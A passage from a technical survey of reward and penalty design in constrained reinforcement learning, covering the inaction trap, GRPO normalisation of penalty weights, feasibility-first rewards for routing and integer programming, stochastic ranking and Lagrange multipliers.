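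An outcome reward protects against inaction only if the agent sometimes earns it. Li and Shi point out that when every attempt in a group fails, the penalty may be the only thing that still affects the update. If seven of eight failed attempts break a rule once and the eighth does nothing, the idle attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. Reducing λ does not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. Early in training on a hard task, many consecutive updates can therefore favour idleness, even though the specification rewards success.

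### Early failures and lasting caution

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, suggest that the timing of penalties matters too. Neural networks are prone to primacy bias, which means they can fit their earliest experience so closely that they are hard to correct with later data. An agent fails most often at the start, so it learns mostly about danger at first. It then avoids places that seem risky and collects little evidence that some of them are safe.

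In one experiment, an agent was trained to cross a small island without entering the water. Entering the water brought a fixed penalty and ended the episode. The agent saw an image of the whole island and came to assign low values to every square, even those far from the water. It had no action for standing still, so it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. A second agent, which also received its distance from the nearest water, learned to reach the goal.

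In a more literal example of inaction from the same paper, a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen without dropping it learned not to move at all. The hand was trained with constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that tries to keep the expected cost below a limit at every update, and it stopped moving when the researchers set that limit to 0.01. Replacing a fixed penalty with an explicit constraint therefore does not rule out policies that do nothing.

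It is less certain that early experience is the cause. The island comparison changed what the agent could see but not when it was penalized. The researchers also tried resetting the agent during training, a known remedy for primacy bias, but the reset agent failed far more often and did not perform much better. The results more directly support the idea that agents become too cautious when they cannot tell dangerous states from safe ones.

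To address policies that do nothing, Mani and colleagues trained a second network to predict how many steps remain before a violation and gave its prediction to the policy. On a driving task with constrained policy optimisation, this raised the success rate from 9% to 47% and cut the total cost during training from 2,715 to 1,997. The success rates varied widely across the five seeds.

### Keeping the task reward dominant

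Li and Shi recommend keeping the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act and using the penalty only to steer how it acts. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe what can happen otherwise. They trained a small language model to write social media posts, with rewards of about 0.1 to 0.8 and several penalties for repetition and copying that could add up to 0.85. The model began echoing simple, safe text, and they cut the penalties by 60–75%. They report one project's difficulties, not a controlled experiment.

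One rule of thumb is that all penalties together should not exceed half the typical reward. This limit may suit stylistic preferences, but it is too low for many hard constraints. The delivery robot earns 6 for the permitted route, so the rule would limit its penalties to 3, but any penalty below 4 makes the forbidden route optimal. A hard constraint requires a minimum penalty, so a designer who needs to make the task more attractive than doing nothing may have to improve the agent's chance of success rather than lower the penalty.

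### Choosing which behaviour to penalise

According to Li and Shi, penalties should also target specific forbidden actions, never a lack of progress. If each unproductive step brings a penalty, the agent can minimize its penalty by taking no steps. The rule must also concern the right action. In a simulated airline service desk, Li and Shi tried generic rules, such as confirming before making a change, that had little to do with whether the customer got the right result. The agent soon stopped making the risky changes. Rules taken from the airline's own policies avoided this, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone.

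The advice about lack of progress applies to agents that can avoid a penalty by stopping. The situation is different if time passes anyway and idling is itself penalized. *CORAL* (2026) trains a simulated car to drive through a city, with a large penalty for running a red light and another for idling. For the delivery robot, a penalty of 5 for waiting raises the upper limit on λ to (6s + 5)/(1 − s). At s = 0.5, values of λ between 14 and 16 now work, where none did before. Like the penalty for slow delivery, a penalty for idling could also make an early crash attractive.

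Some designers reward movement. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot car loses 500 for a crash and earns small amounts for its speed and turning rate, partly to stop it from freezing. This relies on movement leading towards the task, but a car that circles on the spot also earns the reward. In MysteryPath, even tiny rewards for harmless activity can keep agents away from the goal.

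A more targeted option is to reward the permitted alternative. Li and Shi pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, such as looking up a record before changing it. They tried this on software repairs that were too hard for their model. With the outcome reward alone, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With penalties and credits, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and forbidden behaviour fell. Part of the rise came from actions that the credits directly rewarded, and the model still repaired essentially nothing because the credits could not supply the skill it lacked.

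### Getting the agent to its first success

A credit has no effect if the agent never tries the action that earns it. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent must read an access file and request permission before it can change a protected document. If the agent skips a step, the system reports success but changes nothing. No method that relied on reward alone solved the task, because the agent never read the access file, even when its instructions included the rule. After one demonstration, the agent solved every test case.

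Demonstrations can also offset a penalty that is too large. *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalty for a robot that had to press a button. The standard method's policies never touched the button, but every policy solved the task in a version that began policy training in a high-reward region. For the delivery robot, demonstrations that raised s from 0.5 to 0.7 would open the window from 8.3 to 14. This remedy assumes that a person or another search method can already produce permitted solutions.

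Exploration bonuses need no such examples, but they lead the agent into more violations during training. In MysteryPath, agents with a bonus still fell between 6 and 14 times per episode at the end of training. Falls are expected when searching for a hidden path, but they would be unacceptable if each one were a collision with a person. A bonus also helps only if the network can use what the agent discovers, and the network without memory gained nothing from either bonus.

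The size of the bonus also matters. On the version without the charge, more than tripling E3B's weight reduced success to zero in both networks tested, though with only one run each. When the reward already guided agents along the path, adding E3B lowered one network's success from 75% to 61%.

### Phasing in the penalty

If the robot can only practise or wait, the largest penalty that still lets it practise is 6s/(1 − s). This is 1.5 at s = 0.2, 6 at s = 0.5 and 24 at s = 0.8, so the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it as the robot improves. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) uses a schedule of this kind. Simulated drivers first learn to head for their goals from a reward for progress, which later fades to zero while the penalties for collisions and leaving the road increase. *CORAL* likewise introduces its red-light penalty only from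 the second stage of training.

*PACT* (2026) gives another reason to introduce constraints gradually when a robot already has a skill. Enforcing all the constraints at once can change the policy so much that the robot ends up in unfamiliar situations and can no longer do the task. The method therefore tightens the constraints in steps and keeps each new policy close to the last.

Phasing in works less well when breaking the rule is profitable. At s = 0.2, the delivery robot prefers practice to the shortcut only if λ is above 44, so a small early penalty would teach it to cut through the forbidden zone. The approach assumes that what the agent learns under a weak penalty remains useful under a strong one. This is plausible for steering on a motorway, but a robot that has only learned a forbidden shortcut may have to start again. (A Lagrange multiplier that grows during training also phases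 in a penalty, at a pace set by the violations.)

### Removing the option to do nothing

Che and colleagues solve the problem by requiring the model to answer every question during training and to give a confidence level with each answer. The model earns reward for correct answers and for accurate confidence. The system withholds low-confidence answers only after training. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence levels came from a simple readout of the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether the method would work with confidence stated in words.

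The same change would remove the upper limit on the delivery robot's penalty. If the robot has to choose between the two routes, practice is worthwhile whenever λ is above 10/s − 6. This threshold is 44 at s = 0.2 and 14 at s = 0.5, and it keeps falling as the robot improves, so a penalty that is large enough at the start remains large enough. The robot would enter the forbidden zone many times while it learned, which is tolerable only in simulation. It would also need a reliable estimate of its skill after training to know when to wait.

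## Finding a small feasible region

An agent that keeps attempting its task can still learn nothing if almost every attempt is infeasible. Consider the travelling salesman problem with time windows, in which a driver must find a short tour that reaches each customer within a set period. Suppose an untrained policy is on time for each customer with probability 0.8, independently of the others. About 1.2% of its tours are feasible with 20 customers, and about 0.013% with 40. This differs from the inaction trap because the driver cannot choose to wait at the depot.

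If each attempt is feasible with probability p, a group of 64 attempts contains no feasible one with probability (1 − p)⁶⁴:

| p | Groups of 64 with no feasible attempt | Average number of groups up to the first feasible attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 53% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 16 |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 157 |
| 0.0001% | 99.994% | about 15,600 |

A single success can have a large effect. If one attempt in 64 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, GRPO gives the success an advantage of 7.9 and each failure −0.13. The difficulty is finding the first success. Until then, the learner can only compare infeasible attempts with each other.

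### Flat, graded and feasibility-first rewards

The table shows four constructed tours and four ways to reward them. The first two rewards are minus the sum of the tour's length in minutes and a penalty for lateness. The first uses a flat penalty of 100 for any late tour, and the second uses a graded penalty of 1 per minute of lateness. The third and fourth rewards are both 300 minus the length for an on-time tour. For a late tour, the third is zero and the fourth is minus the number of minutes late.

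| Tour | Length | Lateness | Flat penalty | Graded penalty | On-time tours only | Feasibility first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 90 | −280 | −270 | 0 | −90 |
| 2 | 200 | 15 | −300 | −215 | 0 | −15 |
| 3 | 210 | 2 | −310 | −212 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 260 | 0 | −260 | −260 | 40 | 40 |

The flat penalty correctly ranks tour 4 first. But if a group contains only the first three tours, all three receive the same penalty, so it cancels whatever its size, and the update is the same as it would be without time windows. That update reinforces tour 1, which is the shortest and by far the latest, so the policy moves away from the feasible region. If only on-time tours are rewarded, all three tours score zero and the policy does not change.

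Solozabal, Ceberio and Takáč (2020), in *Constrained Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, warn that bad rewards for infeasible solutions can flatten the objective until it has too little information to learn from. They use graded penalties instead. In one of their problems, a factory must schedule jobs so that no machine is idle for longer than a set limit between operations. The penalty is proportional to the total idle time beyond the limit.

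The graded penalty in the table gives the learner a direction, since it ranks tour 3 above tours 1 and 2. But it also ranks tour 3 above the on-time tour, because being 2 minutes late saves 50 minutes of driving. The penalty would have to exceed 25 per minute to reverse this, or 500 per minute if tour 3 were only 6 seconds late. A learner can therefore come very close to the feasible region and still earn more reward by staying outside it. This matters because people rarely accept an almost feasible solution, although an almost optimal one is generally good enough (Whitacre, 2007, *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms*).

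The feasibility-first reward ranks every on-time tour above every late one, as long as all on-time tours take less than 300 minutes. It ranks on-time tours by length and late tours only by lateness, so the learner cannot offset lateness with a shorter drive.

The learner can get stuck even with this reward. Suppose tour 4 visits the city's districts in a different order from tour 3, and every tour in between is later than both. As training makes tour 3 more likely, the policy produces fewer of the unusual tours that might lead to tour 4. Eventually nearly every attempt in a group is 2 minutes late, and the advantages shrink to zero or come from differences that do not matter. A graded reward helps most when reducing the violation bit by bit leads to a feasible solution.

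### Ranking infeasible candidates

Researchers in evolutionary computation faced these problems long before deep reinforcement learning existed. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions. In each generation, it selects the better ones, then alters and combines them to produce new candidates.

The simplest way to enforce a constraint is to discard every infeasible candidate. If the feasible region is small, this may leave nothing to select from. Discarding can also trap a search that has already found feasible solutions. Whitacre writes that nonlinear constraints often break the feasible region into isolated islands. If infeasible candidates are discarded, a population on one island can reach another only if a single alteration happens to cross the gap. Michalewicz argued against discarding them in *Do Not Kill Unfeasible Individuals* (1995).

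Discarding infeasible candidates is also wasteful because the best solutions often lie on the boundary of the feasible region. Improving the objective usually moves a solution closer to violating some constraint. Good delivery plans, for example, tend to have nearly full lorries, so many small changes overload a lorry slightly. The overloaded plan may be one change away from a better feasible plan, but a search that discards it will never make that change.

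Penalties keep these candidates, but the designer has to choose the weight. If it is too small, infeasible candidates with good objective values take over the population. If it is too large, the effect is almost the same as discarding them. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, proposed to balance the objective and the constraints by chance instead. Their method, stochastic ranking, has no penalty weight. It sorts the candidates like this:

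1. Put the candidates in a list, and compute each one's objective value and total violation.
2. Compare the first two. If both are feasible, the one with the better objective value goes first.
3. Otherwise, draw a random number. With probability P, put the one with the better objective value first. With probability 1 − P, put the one with the smaller violation first.
4. Compare the second and third in the same way, and continue to the end of the list.
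5. Go through the list again, up to a fixed number of times. *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) gives a version that stops early if a pass changes nothing.

The algorithm then selects from the top of the list. Whitacre reports recommended settings of P = 0.45 and more passes than there are candidates. *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* (2023) notes that violation takes precedence over the objective whenever P is below 0.5.

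The four delivery plans from the earlier comparison of penalties show the effect of P. Plan A had a task reward of 20 and a total overload of 6 tonnes, B had 22 and 1.5, C had 24 and 4, and D had 18 and none. At P = 0, the final order is always D, B, C, A, the feasibility-first order. At P = 1, the constraint has no influence, and the order is C, B, A, D. At P = 0.45, the order varies from one run to the next. After many passes, the feasible plan D is first about 33% of the time and in the top two about 60% of the time. Plan A never finishes above B or C because it has a lower reward and a larger overload than either.

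An infeasible candidate therefore has a fair chance of surviving if its objective value is good, but it always loses to a candidate with both a better objective value and a smaller violation. The designer doesn't have to decide how much reward a tonne of overload is worth, because the method compares rewards and overloads separately. If there are several constraints, the designer still has to add their violations into one total.

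Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 benchmark problems and found that ranking alone improved the search, without special ways of generating candidates. They later argued in *Constrained evolutionary optimization* that changing the penalty method in an evolutionary algorithm amounts to changing the selection rule.

*A ranking-based evolutionary algorithm for constrained optimization problems* (Hu, Cheung and Wang, 2007) explicitly gives the boundary special status by defining an extended feasible region, which includes some infeasible solutions close to the true feasible region. The algorithm adjusts the extent of the extended region during the search.

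### Crossing the boundary in routing problems

Routing programs also use infeasible solutions. Suppose two lorries are full, and the best plan requires swapping a customer on one for a customer on the other, each with 5 tonnes of goods. If the program moves one customer at a time, the first move overloads a lorry by 5 tonnes and the second removes the overload. A search that accepts only feasible plans can't make the swap one customer at a time. LKH-3, a well-known routing program, penalises overloads instead of forbidding them, so it can pass through the overloaded plan.

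In *Learning to Search Feasible and Infeasible Regions of Routing Problems*, Ma, Cao and Chee (2023) taught a neural network to do the same. Their program, NeuOpt, starts from a random plan. At each step, the network removes a few legs of the route and reconnects the pieces. The basic reward is how much a step shortens the best feasible plan found so far. An infeasible plan receives no reward and no penalty.

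This basic reward gives the network little guidance about when to cross the boundary. Ma and colleagues therefore added two rewards, each with a weight of 0.05, in a scheme called guided infeasible region exploration (GIRE).

The first is a bonus for exploring near the boundary, which the network earns when it finds a new best plan among those that exceed capacity by a limited amount. The limit is the total demand of a tenth of the customers, assuming average demand, or two customers' worth in a problem with 20. This set of plans resembles the extended feasible region of Hu and colleagues.

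The second discourages the search from staying on one side for too long. The program looks at the last 25 steps and estimates two probabilities: that a feasible plan is followed by another feasible one, and that an infeasible plan is followed by another infeasible one. For each probability P, it computes

H(P) = 1 − 0.5 · log₂(2.5πe · P(1 − P))

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The network loses the sum of the two results, multiplied by the average basic reward. H is zero when P is between 0.25 and 0.75, about 0.53 at 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.99 at 0.05 or 0.95. The search can therefore favour one side without a penalty as long as it crosses over regularly. Since the penalty is proportional to the average reward, it should also shrink as improvements become rarer.

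GIRE also gives the network more information. One set of inputs marks the customers at which a lorry exceeds its capacity, and another contains the statistics on recent crossings. Ma and colleagues tested all eight combinations of the two sets of inputs and the extra rewards on problems with 20 customers, with eight training runs for each:

- Marking the violations helped with or without the extra rewards.
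- The crossing statistics helped only in combination with the extra rewards.
- The full scheme found the shortest routes and gave the most consistent results.

Without the extra rewards, training was unstable, and the search tended to stay among feasible plans. In the worst case, an infeasible plan was followed by another infeasible one less than 10% of the time, and the search got trapped in a poor local optimum. Weights of 0.05 worked better than 0.01 or 0.1.

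For problems with 100 customers, the full program came within 0.10% of the best conventional solver in the comparison, while LKH-3 came within 0.54%. In a smaller test with simple exchanges, replacing masking with GIRE reduced the gap to the best result from 0.27% to 0.05%.

These experiments show that infeasible solutions can lead to better feasible ones, but they don't show that the method can find a very small feasible region. In capacitated routing, a feasible plan is easy to find by using more lorries. Ma and colleagues suggest that the scheme could handle time windows by marking the customers the driver reaches too late, but they did not test this.

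The approach also depends on being able to discard infeasible plans. NeuOpt returns the best feasible plan it has found, so an overload during the search does no harm. A robot, by contrast, cannot discard a collision that happened on the way to a better route. Ma and colleagues distinguish their approach from safe reinforcement learning, where the agent has to avoid risky actions altogether.

### Rewarding progress towards feasibility

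For other problems, finding any feasible solution is the main task. In *RL-SPH*, Lee and Kim (2026) study integer linear programming, in which the variables must be whole numbers and both the objective and the constraints are linear. Many scheduling and logistics problems take this form. The RL-SPH agent starts from a solution that is usually infeasible. At each step, it can raise or lower some of the variables by 1, changing up to 16 at once in a problem with 200 variables.

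The reward has two phases. The first lasts until the agent finds a feasible solution, and it is based on three quantities:

- **Bounds.** The agent loses 1 for each variable outside its permitted range, such as a yes/no variable with a value of −1.
- **Violation.** The agent gains the reduction in total violation of the other constraints, or loses the increase. The program divides this by the square root of the number of variables that can change.
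- **Objective.** The program divides the change in the objective by the objective's largest coefficient.

The order of priority comes from the way these are combined. Suppose that 16 variables can change, that a step raises or lowers the total violation by 8, and that the scaled objective changes by 0.5. The violation term is then 8/4 = 2 in size, and the rewards are:

| Variables outside their bounds | Total violation | Objective | Reward |
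|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls | Improves | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| None | Falls | Worsens | 2 |
| None | Rises | Improves | −2 |
| None | Rises | Worsens | −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 |
| One | Falls | Improves | −1 |
| One | Falls | Worsens | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 |

A better objective rewards the agent only if a step reduces the total violation and keeps all variables within their bounds. If a variable leaves its range, the agent gets no credit for reducing other violations, and the program undoes the step. A step that changes nothing reduces the reward by 100, so the agent cannot avoid penalties by standing still.

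The second phase begins once the agent has a feasible solution. If the agent finds a better feasible solution, its reward is the improvement in the objective. If it finds a worse one, it loses twice the difference. An infeasible solution is penalized for its violations, and the penalty is doubled if the objective is no better than the best so far. This steers the agent towards solutions that would be improvements if they were feasible. After each unsuccessful step, the search returns to the best feasible solution.

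Lee and Kim prove that the agent reaches a feasible solution if every step in the first phase reduces the total violation and keeps all variables within their bounds. Because the variables are whole numbers, each reduction has a minimum size. If the total violation starts at 40 and each step removes at least 1, the agent needs at most 40 steps.

The theorem assumes that some step always reduces the violation, which is the hardest part to show. At a near-feasible dead end like tour 3, there may be no such step. The rewards for violation still allow a detour. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, as with the running totals of Yu and colleagues, so an agent that increases the violation by 5 and later removes that increase loses nothing overall.

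The objective terms do not cancel in the same way, which leaves a loophole. Suppose an agent repeats a loop of three steps within the bounds. The first lowers the violation by 1 and improves the objective by 1. The second raises the violation by 2 and improves the objective by 1. The third returns to the start, so it lowers the violation by 1 and worsens the objective by 2. The violation terms sum to zero, but the agent keeps the bonus from the first step because the other two steps don't change its reward for the objective. In principle, it could repeat this loop forever without reaching a feasible solution.

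In practice, the trained agents met the theorem's conditions 95.2% of the time, averaged over five types of problem, and recovered when they didn't. They found a feasible solution to all 100 test problems of each type, whether they started from a random solution or from a rounded solution to an easier version that allows fractions. With random starts, they found the first feasible solution in less than 2 seconds on average for every type.

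Lee and Kim compared this with four families of standard methods for finding a first feasible solution. Only the rounding methods matched the agent in solving every problem. On set covering, which asks for the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that covers everything, the rounding methods took an average of 104 seconds to find a feasible solution, while the agent with random starts took 0.19 seconds. The faster random starts sometimes led to worse final solutions. On problems with general integer variables, the agent's final solutions were 28% away from the best known ones when it started randomly, compared with 0.2% when it started from the rounded solution. The standard methods ran inside a solver with some of its main features turned off, so the results do not show that the agent is better than a complete solver.

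The comparison with DiffILO is more relevant to the choice of reward. DiffILO trains a network on a single loss that adds weighted penalties for constraint violations to the objective, with no strict priority between them. In Lee and Kim's tests, it found no feasible solutions for set covering or combinatorial auctions in hundreds of thousands of tries. They think the objective outweighed the constraints. When their own agent started from DiffILO's infeasible solutions, it made all of them feasible.

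This is weaker evidence against weighted penalties than it seems. DiffILO's developers had reported average feasibility rates of 51% for set covering and 99% for auctions, so its failure probably depends on the particular problems or settings. The two methods also differ in more than how they treat constraints, since DiffILO doesn't improve its solutions step by step.

RL-SPH also relies on more than the reward. In the first phase, it mostly lets the agent change variables that appear in violated constraints, which requires access to the constraints. When Lee and Kim chose the variables at random instead, the agent found no feasible solutions to the auction problems within 100 seconds. On two other types of problem, it needed about ten times as many steps. Removing the network component that relates distant variables to each other also reduced success on the auctions to zero. Neither change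 altered the reward, so a reward that pointed toward feasibility was not enough without an effective way to search.

### Rewarding only feasible solutions

If the policy already produces feasible solutions fairly often, the designer may not need to rank the infeasible ones. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza et al., 2026) tested this with a 14-billion-parameter language model. In each problem, the task is to select the items with the highest total value, where some pairs of items add value when selected together and others reduce it. The selection must respect limits on its size and on groups of items. Some items require others, and some exclude each other. The model writes a program to search for a good selection, and the training system runs the program and scores the result.

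The largest part of the reward, weighted 0.7, is the selection's value on a scale from 0 to 1. This part is zero if the selection violates any constraint. Training used GRPO with groups of 64 programs and ran for 90 updates. Across three runs, an average of 97.8% of the model's solutions to the test problems were feasible.

Such a strict rule would have failed if most groups had contained no feasible solutions. To check this, Massoudi and colleagues repeated the training and recorded 1,284 groups. They found that 85.8% of these contained at least one feasible solution:

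| Part of training | Groups with a feasible solution | Mean number of feasible solutions out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 88.8% | 23.3 |
| Middle | 82.5% | 39.5 |
| Late | 86.3% | 50.9 |

The early average corresponds to a feasibility rate of 36%. If this rate had applied to every problem, an empty group would have been practically impossible, but 11% of the early groups were empty, so the rate must vary widely between problems. The formula (1 − p)⁶⁴ works only with the value of p for a particular problem, and using the overall average underestimates the number of empty groups.

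The share of empty groups (those with no feasible solutions) did not noticeably fall during training either, even though the model learned from the other groups. The improvement came from those other groups, where the mean number of feasible solutions rose from about 26 to about 59.

Feasible solutions were also fairly easy to find in this task. A simple greedy method found one for 98.3% of the test problems, although these solutions often had poor values. Even before training, the language model found one for 85.6% of the problems, given 64 attempts at each. The experiment therefore shows that a strict rule can work when the feasible region is easy to reach, but it provides little evidence about regions that the policy almost never reaches.

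Massoudi and colleagues also tried a softer rule, which subtracted 0.15 from the scaled value for each violation instead of setting the value to zero. Only 57.4% of the solutions were then feasible. This may be because a solution with one violation could now earn more than a feasible one if its scaled value was at least 0.25 higher, which was impossible under the strict rule, other things being equal. The softer rule guided the model towards fewer violations, which it hardly needed, and no longer put feasibility first.

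Besides the strict rule, a smaller part of the reward gave the model 0.06 for a feasible solution and subtracted between 0.006 and 0.04 for an infeasible one, depending on the number of violations. These amounts are tiny next to the 0.7 for value, but if all 64 solutions are infeasible and otherwise alike, GRPO's normalisation makes differences in the penalty count as much as large differences in value would in another group. The complete reward is close to the feasibility-first reward for the driver, in which infeasible solutions get a small graded penalty and feasible ones are scored on the objective.

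Two other results suggest caution. In one variant, the researchers removed the checks that discouraged simplistic programs and gave every infeasible solution the same partial credit, regardless of its number of violations. The feasibility rate fell to 74.8% and varied widely between runs. In another, they changed only the formula that scales the value of a selection. Two of the three runs ended with feasibility rates below 58%, while the third reached 98.5%. The new formula made the scaled values smaller, which narrowed the margin between feasible and infeasible solutions. This may explain the two failures, but not why the third run succeeded.

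The same approach worked on a standard scheduling problem after the researchers adapted the program checks to it, and 99.3% of the solutions were feasible.

Before training, a designer can estimate whether a reward for feasible solutions alone is likely to work by running the untrained policy 64 times on each of a hundred problems and counting the groups of 64 that contain at least one feasible solution. The main experiment trained on 360 such groups. If each solution had a 1% chance of being feasible, about 170 of the groups would contain a feasible one. At 0.01%, only two or three would. When so few groups contain a feasible solution, the designer could add a graded penalty for infeasible solutions, start with easier problems or supply demonstrations. If many groups already contain feasible solutions, a graded penalty is less important, and any penalty used should be small enough that no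 infeasible solution can outscore a feasible one.

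## Choosing the weights by search and by feedback

The formulas for a sufficient penalty depend on quantities that designers rarely know, such as the longest time to failure or the best return of a safe policy. In practice, designers either train agents with different weights until one behaves well or let the training algorithm adjust the weight in response to violations.

### The cost of searching

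Roy and colleagues measured how quickly the computation needed to search for weights grows as requirements are added. They trained a simulated video-game character to walk to a goal under up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, plus small rewards for getting closer. Each step on which it broke a requirement lost it a fixed amount, the weight for that requirement. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

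| Requirements | Training runs | Agents that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Most weights between 0.1 and 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1. Each run took 3 million steps, so the largest search used over a billion steps, and it produced no acceptable agent. With seven values per weight, a search over five requirements would need 16,807 runs.

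A better search method would need fewer runs, and a good combination of weights may lie between the grid values. The task also allowed some violations, so a weight could be too high as well as too low. When no violations are allowed, the theory sets only a minimum weight, although very large penalties still make learning harder.

With a single weight, a designer can search by bisection. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a neural network that must drop at least half of its parameters. The first two runs used one weight that left 25% of the parameters and another that left 85%. Each later run used a weight between the two that had given the closest results on either side of the target. Five more runs, seven in total, brought the result within one percentage point of the target. Bisection works only if the result moves steadily with the weight. If the trade-off curve has a dent at the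 target, no weight gives the wanted result. With several weights, there is no single direction to search in.

### Why weights are hard to guess

A penalty weight converts cost into reward, so its value depends on the units of both. If a designer measures an overload in kilograms instead of tonnes, the same penalty needs a weight a thousand times smaller. If the designer doubles every task reward, every weight has to double too. Ramirez and colleagues add that changing a weight often has a nonlinear effect, which makes it hard to predict the next run from the last one.

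Weights also interact. Suppose the delivery robot must stay out of the forbidden zone and keep its battery from running low. It has three possible routes, and each violation has a cost of 1. The last two columns show the penalised reward when the zone weight is 4 and the battery weight is either 1 or 4.

| Route | Task reward | Rule broken | Battery weight 1 | Battery weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
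| Through the zone | 10 | Zone | 6 | 6 |
| Detour without charging | 8 | Battery | 7 | 4 |
| Detour with charging | 5 | None | 5 | 5 |

At a battery weight of 1, the robot avoids the zone but lets its battery run low. Raising that weight to 4 keeps the battery charged, but the robot goes through the zone again, even though the zone weight has not changed. The robot obeys both rules only if the battery weight is above 3 and the zone weight is above 5. A designer who tuned the weights one at a time would have to retune the first after setting the second.

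A weight that works for one task may fail on another. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) applied the same weights to six simulated robots, which had to move while keeping their average motor torque below 25%. Each cell gives the final torque, then the reward.

| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 |
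| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 |

A weight of 0.1 worked well for the ant but was too small for the swimmer and the humanoid, and it left the half-cheetah with no reward. The humanoid used slightly more torque with the largest penalty than with none. One possible reason is that its episode ends when it falls, so a large penalty at every step could have made an early fall attractive.

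The exact weight sometimes seems to matter little. In the same table, a thousandfold increase from 0.1 to 100 changed almost nothing for the half-cheetah and the ant. In the smallest search by Roy and colleagues, all seven weights, which spanned a hundredfold range, met the marker requirement. This fits the theory of exact penalties, in which any weight above the threshold works. With a single constraint, finding the right order of magnitude may therefore be enough. But the hopper lost more than half of its reward between 0.1 and 100, so overshooting can be harmful.

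### How group normalisation changes a weight

In GRPO, the weight a designer sets can differ greatly from the weight that affects the update. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to compute the advantage. The usual way combines the reward and the penalties into one score, then normalises that score within the group. The alternative normalises the reward and each cost separately, then combines them using the weights.

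They prove that with the usual order, the effective weight on a normalised cost is

λ · σ_c / σ_s

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the cost within the group and σ_s is that of the combined score. The effective weight therefore changes from one group to the next.

Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, entering lava has a cost of 1, λ is 0.01, and two of eight attempts enter lava. If no attempt reaches the goal, the attempts differ only in their penalties, so σ_s is 0.01 times σ_c and the effective weight is 1. The attempts that enter lava get an advantage of −1.73 and the others get 0.58, just as they would with λ = 100. If instead four attempts reach the goal, including one of the two that enter lava, σ_c is 0.43 and σ_s is 0.50, so the effective weight is about 0.0087. The penalty is more than a hundred times stronger in the first group than in the second. If the learner normalises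 reward and cost separately before combining them, the weight is 0.01 in both groups.

Girgis and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small grid world where a fifth of the tiles were lava. When they combined the goal reward and lava penalty before normalising, even a weight of 0.01, the smallest nonzero value they tried, nearly eliminated visits to lava. When they normalised first, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agents reached the goal more often. An untrained agent seldom reaches a randomly placed goal. Many early groups therefore probably contained no successes, so the lava penalty had its full effect even at a small weight.

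When the constraint is hard, nearly eliminating lava visits is not a problem, but applying the full penalty in groups without a success can also lead to the inaction trap.

Normalising first puts the weights on a roughly standard scale. Suppose a group of the delivery robot's attempts contains only permitted routes and trips through the forbidden zone. The normalised reward and the normalised cost are identical, so any weight above 1 discourages the forbidden trips. With the original rewards, the threshold was 4. Here it is 1, and it stays at 1 if the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten. If the group also contains waits, the threshold is lower.

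However, normalising discards how severe a violation was. If one attempt in eight violates a constraint, that attempt's normalised cost is 2.65 whether it scratched a wall or destroyed the robot. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalising first does not preserve the original objective, but they justify it on the grounds that it makes learning more stable.

They also tested both orders on a driving benchmark, where a model with 3 billion parameters plans a car's path for the next four seconds. The overall score for a scene falls to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. In the versions with Lagrange multipliers, training adjusted the weights to aim for 99% compliance with each of the first three rules. The results on real scenes were:

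| Training method | Overall score | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 95.3% | 78.9% |
| Equal fixed weights, combined first | 0.445 | 89.1% | 62.5% |
| Equal fixed weights, normalised first | 0.490 | 90.8% | 66.1% |
| Tuned fixed weights, combined first | 0.463 | 88.7% | 64.3% |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalised first | 0.623 | 93.2% | 76.5% |
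| Lagrange multipliers, combined first | 0.743 | 95.5% | 88.7% |
| Lagrange multipliers, normalised first | 0.774 | 95.7% | 92.8% |
| PPO with Lagrange multipliers | 0.737 | 98.6% | 89.1% |

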